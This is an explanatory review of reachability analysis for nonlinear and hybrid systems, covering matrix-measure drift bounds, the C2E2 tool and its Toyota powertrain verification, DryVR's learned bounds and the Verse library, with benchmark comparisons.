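Fan and Mitra then worked with James Kapinski and Xiaoqing Jin of Toyota to automate the choice of coordinates. Their algorithm, presented in *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems* (Fan, Kapinski and colleagues, 2016), chooses a matrix $M$ and measures the gap $y$ between two trajectories by $\sqrt{y^TMy}$. A ball in this distance is an ellipsoid, so the tube can be wide in one direction and narrow in another.

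The growth rate under a given distance is the matrix measure of the Jacobian. For ordinary distance, this is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, which the 2015 algorithm bounds. For the distance defined by $M$, it is at most $c$ exactly when

$$A^TM+MA-2cM$$

is negative semidefinite, where $A$ is the Jacobian. This resembles the condition for a contraction metric, but it has to hold only on $S$, and $c$ may be positive. For a fixed $c$, the condition is linear in $M$, so a computer can look for a suitable $M$ by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. The algorithm repeats this for different values of $c$ and keeps the lowest that works.

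The condition must hold for each of the infinitely many Jacobians that occur in $S$. Fan and colleagues enclose them in an interval matrix, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry. They then offer two ways to reduce the problem to a finite one. The vertex method checks every matrix whose entries all sit at one of their limits, which is enough because every other matrix in the interval is a weighted average of these. The interval-norm method optimises $M$ for the central matrix alone and adds a margin to cover the others.

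Their worked example is

$$v'=\tfrac12(v^2+w^2),\qquad w'=-v,$$

with $v$ between $-2$ and $-1$ and $w$ between 2 and 3.

| Method | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2015 algorithm | 1.0178 |
| Exact maximum under ordinary distance | 0.618 |
| Interval norm, as published | 0.3081 |
| Vertex matrices | −0.3 |

The paper doesn't give the exact maximum, but it follows from the Jacobian, whose symmetric part has its largest eigenvalue at $v=-1$, $w=3$. This maximum separates two sources of slack in the 2015 result. About 0.4 comes from the rough allowance for variation over $S$. Another 0.9 comes from using ordinary distance, and no better estimate of the eigenvalues could remove it.

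The published interval-norm figure, 0.3081, doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which gives about 0.64 for the printed $M$. That is no better than the exact rate under ordinary distance. But 0.3081 is still an upper bound for that $M$, so the error doesn't make the example unsound.

A low rate may not give a tight bound over a short interval. In this example $v$ rises at a speed of at least 2.5, so every trajectory leaves the region within 0.4 time units. Over that time, the rate of $-0.3$ shrinks the ellipsoid by 11%, but converting from ordinary distance and back could enlarge the bound by a factor of up to 1.77. The 2016 algorithm therefore carries the ellipsoid from one step to the next. It keeps the old $M$ as long as it gives an acceptable rate. Otherwise it finds a new $M$ and the smallest ellipsoid of the new shape that contains the old one.

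The vertex method needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. A model with $n$ variables can have $2^{n^2}$ vertex matrices, or about 560 trillion for seven variables. Only matrix entries that vary add to this number, so the example above has just four vertex matrices. The interval-norm method needs only one matrix condition regardless of the number of variables, and Fan and colleagues used it for their larger models.

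The new distances help most with systems whose trajectories converge. For the circuit in the previous section, the 2015 algorithm without a coordinate change gives a rate of 0.118, so its tube slowly widens even though the current dies away. The best ellipsoid gives a rate of $-1$. Fan and colleagues prove more generally that if a single $M$ gives a negative rate at every state, the width the algorithm adds to the simulation shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that the algorithm always uses this $M$, but the published procedure may pick other matrices.

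### Measured against Flow*

Fan and colleagues compared the new algorithm with Flow* on eleven models, this time with simulations from CAPD, a validated solver. The table shows the enclosure's volume at the final time for seven of the models, as a multiple of the initial volume.

| Model | Variables | Seconds, new | Seconds, Flow* | Volume, new | Volume, Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 0.00046 | 0.00016 |
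| Brusselator | 2 | 5.49 | 6.66 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Diode oscillator | 2 | 40.54 | 214.4 | 0.000009 | 0.65 |
| Saturation | 6 | 2.74 | 5,245 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Laub-Loomis (molecular network) | 7 | 7.12 | 355.1 | 6.44 | 0.88 |
| Polynomial system | 12 | 3.92 | 5,525 | 45.7 | 29 billion |
| Helicopter (linear) | 28 | 4.31 | 288.2 | 0.55 | $6\times10^{39}$ |

The new algorithm was faster on ten of the eleven models, often by a factor of more than 30. Flow* was more precise on five of them, so the new algorithm's main advantage is speed. The enormous volumes in the last two rows look worse than they are, because volume multiplies the error across all the variables. For the helicopter, $6\times10^{39}$ corresponds to a factor of about 26 in each of 28 directions.

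The 2015 algorithm was usually faster than the new one but much less precise. On the diode oscillator, it took 1.4 seconds, and its final enclosure had 106 times the initial volume.

### Other ways to bound the drift

Maidens and Arcak had already used matrix measures for this purpose in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures* (2015). They widened simulations step by step with local bounds on the matrix measure, updating the distance along the way. Their method handled models with up to 200 variables, but the user had to supply the bound on the matrix measure. In the master's thesis *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures* (2016), Fan calls this the closest work and presents automation as the main difference.

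Maidens and Arcak also chose $M$ differently, minimising the volume of the next enclosure instead of the growth rate, because a distance with a low growth rate may fit the current enclosure badly. On a diode oscillator, their method took 7,979 seconds when it updated the distance this way, compared with 158 seconds with ordinary distance.

Lagrangian reachability starts from the sensitivity matrix instead of the Jacobian. Cyranka and colleagues use interval arithmetic to enclose the sensitivity matrices of all trajectories from the ball, not just the central one. The largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector is a proven bound. Ordinary sensitivity analysis doesn't provide one for nonlinear equations. The first version enclosed the states only at separate points in time. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues,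 2018) also encloses the states between those points, when a system might otherwise enter the unsafe set unnoticed. It also gives a formula for $M$, which avoids semidefinite programming.

Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues improved on that formula in *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020). The 2018 version minimised the stretching factor, which does not guarantee the smallest enclosure. The 2020 version transforms the previous ellipsoid by the sensitivity matrix of the central trajectory, and they prove that the resulting shape has the smallest volume for that matrix. They did not test it against C2E2, because C2E2 refines its tubes for a particular unsafe set, so their results don't show which approach is tighter. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube, a later tool from this line of work, to enclose the behaviour of neural-network controllers, but GoTube's bounds are statistical rather than proven.

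Other papers have kept closer to the 2016 method. *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025) applies a similar search, segment by segment, to rotating bodies, and credits Fan for the use of interval arithmetic. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) changes coordinates to separate the oscillating parts of a power grid model from the rest, then encloses the oscillating parts in balls and the rest in boxes.

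### How the error accumulates

All the step-by-step methods work less well when trajectories diverge. Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, and the dynamics stretch that enclosure along with any slack in it. In a nonlinear model, a wider enclosure also includes more extreme values of the Jacobian, which raises the growth rate for the next step.

The equation $x'=x^2$ shows how much this matters even with an exact simulation and infinitely short steps. From a starting value of 1 and a radius of 0.2, the highest true trajectory reaches 3.0 at $t=0.5$, while the tube reaches 3.33. The tube becomes infinite at $t=0.71$, and the highest trajectory at $t=0.83$. The 2016 method gives the same tube, because with one variable there is no shape to choose. Reducing the radius to 0.1 cuts the tube's excess over the highest trajectory at $t=0.5$ from 0.33 to 0.06, so the verification loop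 can still succeed, but it needs more simulations.

Fan and colleagues consider some accumulation unavoidable for such systems and try to keep the slack in each step small. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, reduce this slack further by using the fact that one of the two trajectories is known. They move from the simulated state to the other state one variable at a time instead of in a straight line. While the first variable changes, the others keep their simulated values, so they need to bound the first column of the Jacobian only along a line. The resulting interval matrix is never larger than the ordinary one.

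*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) lets the shape of the enclosure vary continuously instead of fixing it for each segment. The algorithm makes repeated passes along the simulation and adjusts the shape to reduce the final volume. On the Van der Pol oscillator, the first pass accumulated too much error to reach the time limit of 7. After 1,500 passes, which took 24 seconds, the algorithm reached the limit by making the enclosure wider early on so that it would be narrower at the end.

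## C2E2 and what it verified

The drift bounds above apply to a system that follows a single differential equation. Control software usually switches a system between several equations, for instance when a car goes from cruising to braking. C2E2 (Compare-Execute-Check-Engine) extends the verification loop to systems that switch.

### A pacemaker as a hybrid automaton

C2E2 takes its models in the form of hybrid automata. Duggirala and colleagues illustrate them with a simplified heart cell and its pacemaker. Two variables, $u$ and $v$, describe the electrical state of the cell, and a clock $t$ measures the time since the last switch. A hybrid automaton consists of:

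- Modes, each with its own differential equation. The pacemaker stimulates the cell in one mode, stimOn, and leaves it alone in the other, stimOff. In stimOn the cell follows $u'=(0.1-u)(u-1)u-v$ and $v'=u-2v$.
- Guards, which are the conditions for switching. The pacemaker can leave stimOn once $t\ge5$.
- Resets, which set the variables' values after a switch. Leaving stimOn sets the clock back to zero and doesn't change $u$ or $v$.
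- Invariants, which are conditions that must hold for the system to remain in a mode. An invariant of $t\le5$ in stimOn, for example, would force the pacemaker to switch off by time 5.

A guard permits a switch but doesn't force it. Without an invariant, the pacemaker could switch off at time 5, 6 or 7, so one initial state can lead to many different runs, called executions. Safety now means that no execution enters the unsafe set within a given time and number of switches.

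### Carrying a reachtube through a switch

Within a mode, C2E2 computes a reachtube and cuts it off once it lies entirely outside the invariant. Wherever a region of the tube meets a guard, C2E2 applies the reset and uses the result as the initial set for a new tube in the next mode.

A region may contain states that no execution reaches. If only those states satisfy the guard, the switch never happens, and the tube computed after it corresponds to no real execution. An unsafe state found in that tube would not prove the system unsafe.

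C2E2 tags each region "must" if some execution definitely reaches it, and "may" otherwise. A region keeps the tag "must" only if it and all earlier regions in the tube lie inside the invariant. After a switch, the new region is "must" only if the old one was "must" and lay entirely inside the guard. The initial balls need tags too, because a ball at the edge of the initial set can extend outside it.

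Suppose the time steps in the pacemaker model are 0.3 long. The region for clock values from 4.8 to 5.1 lies partly outside the guard, so a switch from it leads to a "may" region. The next region, from 5.1 to 5.4, lies inside the guard and leads to a "must" region, provided the invariant lets the clock run that long.

C2E2 returns "safe" if every region, whatever its tag, avoids the unsafe set. It returns "unsafe" only if a "must" region lies entirely inside the unsafe set. Otherwise it refines the balls and time steps as before.

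Duggirala and colleagues proved in 2015 that this algorithm is sound, given correct simulations and drift bounds, and that it always finishes if the system is robustly safe or robustly unsafe. A hybrid automaton is robustly safe if it stays safe when its guards, invariants, initial set and unsafe set are all enlarged by some small amount. It is robustly unsafe if it stays unsafe when they are all shrunk by some small amount. For a single differential equation, any trajectory that enters an open unsafe set is enough to guarantee an answer. With switches, the execution must also pass through each guard with some margin.

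### Guards without thickness

C2E2 originally read models from Stateflow, a MathWorks program for drawing control logic as diagrams. Stateflow switches modes as soon as a guard holds, so the pacemaker leaves stimOn at exactly $t=5$. Under this rule, the guard becomes a surface with no thickness.

A region with any width can't fit inside such a guard, so every region after the first switch would be "may", and C2E2 could never prove a later violation. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Shrinking a surface leaves nothing, so a system that becomes unsafe only after a switch isn't robustly unsafe. Duggirala and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may run forever on these models. C2E2 checks a slightly perturbed version of the model, a remedy they call a heuristic.

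If the perturbation enlarges the guards and invariants, a "safe" answer still applies to the original model, because the enlarged model includes all of the original's executions. An "unsafe" answer might not apply, because the unsafe execution could switch at 4.99, which Stateflow wouldn't allow. An engineer should therefore replay a counterexample on the original Stateflow model before trusting it.

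### Three versions of the tool

The 2013 version handled only systems whose switching times the user wrote into the model, and it did not allow the state to jump at a switch. The 2015 version added guards and resets, but the user still had to enter a drift bound for every mode. Given those bounds, it proved the pacemaker model safe over 15 time units in 18 seconds, and it took 2 seconds on a requirement that the model violated. On a nonlinear navigation problem with four modes, the corresponding times were 124 and 5 seconds.

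*Automatic reachability analysis for nonlinear hybrid models with C2E2* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for users to enter bounds by hand. This version of C2E2 derived the Jacobian symbolically from the model's equations, then used Fan and Mitra's 2015 algorithm to compute a local discrepancy function along each simulation. It worked for equations built from polynomial, trigonometric, exponential and logarithmic functions.

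The new version also treated linear modes and constant-rate variables, such as clocks, separately. In a linear mode the Jacobian is constant, so C2E2 computes one bound and uses it throughout. Including constant-rate variables in the Jacobian would keep the computed growth rate at zero or above, even if everything else in the system converged. C2E2 therefore bounds the other variables separately and widens a clock's value by the size of its initial range.

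Fan and colleagues write that the 2016 version kept the guarantees of soundness and relative completeness. But users could choose between the validated solver CAPD and the ordinary solver in the Boost library, and a "safe" answer obtained with Boost is not strictly a proof. The drift bound also depends on a Lipschitz constant, and the paper doesn't explain how the tool gets it.

### Toyota's powertrain

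C2E2's best-known result concerns an engine controller. In 2014, researchers at Toyota published three models of a powertrain as a challenge to builders of verification tools. The controller has to keep the air-to-fuel ratio near a target, because the ratio affects emissions, fuel use and torque. *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* (2015), by Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, reports what they believed to be the first proof for any of the three models. They write that Flow*, another verification tool, could not verify the same model, although it accepts models of this type.

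The model has four modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. Its variables are the air pressure in the intake manifold, the controller's estimate of that pressure, the air-fuel ratio, a running correction term, and the throttle angle set by the driver. These variables change according to polynomial equations. The target air-fuel ratio is 14.7, except in power mode, where it is 12.5.

| Mode | Ratio must stay within | Period (model's time units) | Answer | Simulations | Time |
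|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% of 14.7 | 9 to 20 | holds | 53 | 11 min 58 s |
| Startup | 20% of 14.7 | 0 to 9 | holds | 50 | 10 min 21 s |
| Startup | 2% of 14.7 | 0 to 9 | violated | 2 | 24 s |
| Normal | 5% of 14.7 | 9 to 20 | holds | 50 | 10 min 28 s |
| Power | 20% of 12.5 | 9 to 20 | holds | 53 | 11 min 12 s |
| Power | 10% of 12.5 | 9 to 20 | violated | 4 | 43 s |
| Startup | 10% of 14.7 | 1 to 4 after the throttle opens | holds | 50 | 10 min 40 s |
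| Normal | 2% of 14.7 | 1 to 4 after the throttle opens | holds | 50 | 10 min 15 s |
| Power | 5% of 12.5 | 1 to 4 after entering the mode | holds | 53 | 11 min 35 s |
| Power | 5% of 12.5 | 0.5 to 4 after entering the mode | violated | 4 | 45 s |

One of the violations was predictable. The engine enters power mode from normal mode, where the ratio is at least 13.97 (5% below 14.7). The 10% requirement for power mode allows at most 13.75, so the engine violates it at the moment of the switch, assuming the switch itself doesn't change the ratio. The last two rows are more useful to an engineer because they show that the ratio is always within 5% of the new target one time unit after the engine enters power mode, but not always after half a time unit.

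Fan, Duggirala and colleagues did much of the work for these results manually, as *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2* (2015) describes. They redrew Toyota's diagram as a hybrid automaton and wrote part of the simulation code by hand because C2E2 couldn't read the table of coefficients. They also had to decide how often to change coordinates, and chose to do so only every three time units because each change could widen the tube by a factor of about 20 in startup mode and about 200 in the others. The 2016 version of C2E2 automated much of this work. Both powertrain papers describe the simulations as validated, but neither names the solver.

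The proofs cover only two families of driver behaviour, because C2E2 couldn't take an arbitrary throttle signal as input. In one, the engine switches from startup to normal mode at some moment between times 9.00 and 9.01. In the other, it goes from startup to normal, then to power, and back to normal. Duggirala and colleagues also had to leave out Toyota's requirements that involve integrals over time. C2E2 could not handle the most detailed model in the suite, because that model contains time delays and lookup tables.

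It isn't clear that any other tool has since proved the same model safe. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) used statistics to check the most detailed model. They found that the required properties hold for at least 98% of the possible initial conditions, so violations remain possible in the rest. According to the *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (2017), a tool competition that year also used a Toyota powertrain model, but the task was to find violations.

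How well a proof about a simplified model applies to a real engine depends partly on how closely that model matches the detailed one. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses statistical tests to compare the air-fuel ratio in the two models.

### Heart cells and landing aircraft

The networks of heart cells that Huang and colleagues verified in 2014 became a test case for the automatic version of C2E2. Fan and colleagues report that in 2016 it verified a ten-variable network in under 10 seconds, while Flow* took 500 seconds. They give no settings for either tool, so the comparison is only rough.

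Also in 2014, Duggirala, Mitra, Viswanathan and Le Wang worked with César Muñoz of NASA on a protocol for aircraft landing in parallel. For this work, they extended the algorithm to handle temporal precedence, the requirement that one event always come before another. An invariant can't express this directly because it constrains the state at each moment rather than the order of events.

### Learning the bound from data

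C2E2 needs equations it can differentiate, but many industrial models exist only as simulators that mix equations with software and lookup tables. Fan, Qi, Mitra and Viswanathan built the DryVR tool for such models and presented it in *DRYVR* (2017). The user provides a simulator and a graph of which mode switches can happen and when. DryVR then estimates the drift bound from simulations.

It looks for the same constants $K$ and $\gamma$ that users of C2E2 once typed in. Taking logarithms of the exponential bound gives

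$$\ln\frac{|\xi(x,t)-\xi(x',t)|}{|x-x'|}\le\gamma t+\ln K.$$

Each pair of simulations gives points on a graph of log-growth against time. A valid bound is a straight line above all possible points, whereas DryVR finds a line above the points it has sampled.

According to the paper, if DryVR draws at least $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta$ points independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the line fails for less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all points, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, the formula gives 461 points. The number actually needed is somewhat higher, because the short proof treats the set of failures as fixed in advance, but that set depends on the sample.

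In practice, DryVR used 10 to 20 simulations per mode, and points from the same simulation aren't independent, so the experiments are better evidence for the learned bounds than the theorem is. Fan and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,000 new simulations per mode. The bounds were correct at 96% of the points with more than 10 training simulations, and at over 99.9% with more than 20. That is impressive for so little data, but a proof of safety requires a bound that always holds, and a dangerous trajectory could be among the exceptions.

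DryVR took 217 seconds to verify a powertrain model whose controller samples the engine periodically, and 208 seconds to verify a scenario in which one car overtakes another. Its results could also be extended to longer runs. If a cycle of mode switches always ends inside the set of states where it began, a safety result for one cycle holds for any number of repetitions. In the powertrain, a cycle that began with air-fuel ratios from 14.68 to 14.71 ended with ratios from 14.69 to 14.70, and the other variables also stayed within their starting ranges.

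### Verse and current tools

Mitra's group then worked on making verification easier to use. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library for scenarios with several vehicles or drones. The user writes each agent's decision logic in Python, places the agents on a map, and specifies what their sensors can detect. Verse builds the hybrid automaton from this description and explores only the combinations of modes that the agents reach. By default it computes reachtubes within each mode with an existing method, usually DryVR's. With DryVR, its "safe" answers depend on a learned drift bound, so they are not strict proofs.

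*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) compares the Verse library with CORA and JuliaReach, two current tools that compute reachable sets directly. The table shows four of the six benchmarks. "Size" is the final set's total width across all variables divided by the initial set's, so smaller is better. The runs date from the 2023 version of Verse.

| Model | Variables | Seconds: Verse | CORA | JuliaReach | Size: Verse | CORA | JuliaReach |
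|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Van der Pol | 4 | 0.63 | 297 | 8.4 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Laub-Loomis | 7 | 0.86 | 154 | 13.4 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.051 |
| Space station (linear) | 273 | 10.8 | 23.7 | 42.1 | 1.52 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Gearbox (switching) | 4 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 9.7 | 1,915 | 17.6 | 2.2 |

Verse is very fast on the nonlinear models that don't switch, but its results on the gearbox are too loose to be much use. Li and colleagues attribute the looseness to Verse storing sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box can't represent two variables rising and falling together, so every switch adds states that the system can't reach. CORA and JuliaReach use shapes that represent such relationships.

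The same weakness appears in newer tests with a line of braking vehicles. Verse was 21 to 42 times faster than JuliaReach. But the minimum gap it could guarantee between vehicles fell from 11.1 metres with two vehicles to 4.3 metres with four, while JuliaReach guaranteed about 11.9 metres in both cases. Li and colleagues are working on a more precise representation, which in preliminary tests cut the width of the reachable sets by up to half. Verse also can't handle agents whose equations depend on each other continuously, so a network of coupled heart cells would have to be modelled as a single agent.

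C2E2 no longer seems to be under active development. The latest news on its website is the 2020 open-source release of version 2.1, which dropped support for Stateflow. The download page gives installation instructions for Ubuntu 16.04, a version of Linux from 2016.

Entries in the yearly ARCH competition for verification tools support the same conclusion. The *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (2018) lists C2E2 in the category for linear systems, and Geretti's *ARCH-COMP23 Nonlinear Dynamics* (2023) lists Verse in the nonlinear category. Neither was among the five tools in the nonlinear category in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), or the six in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026). CORA and JuliaReach took part in both 2025 and 2026.
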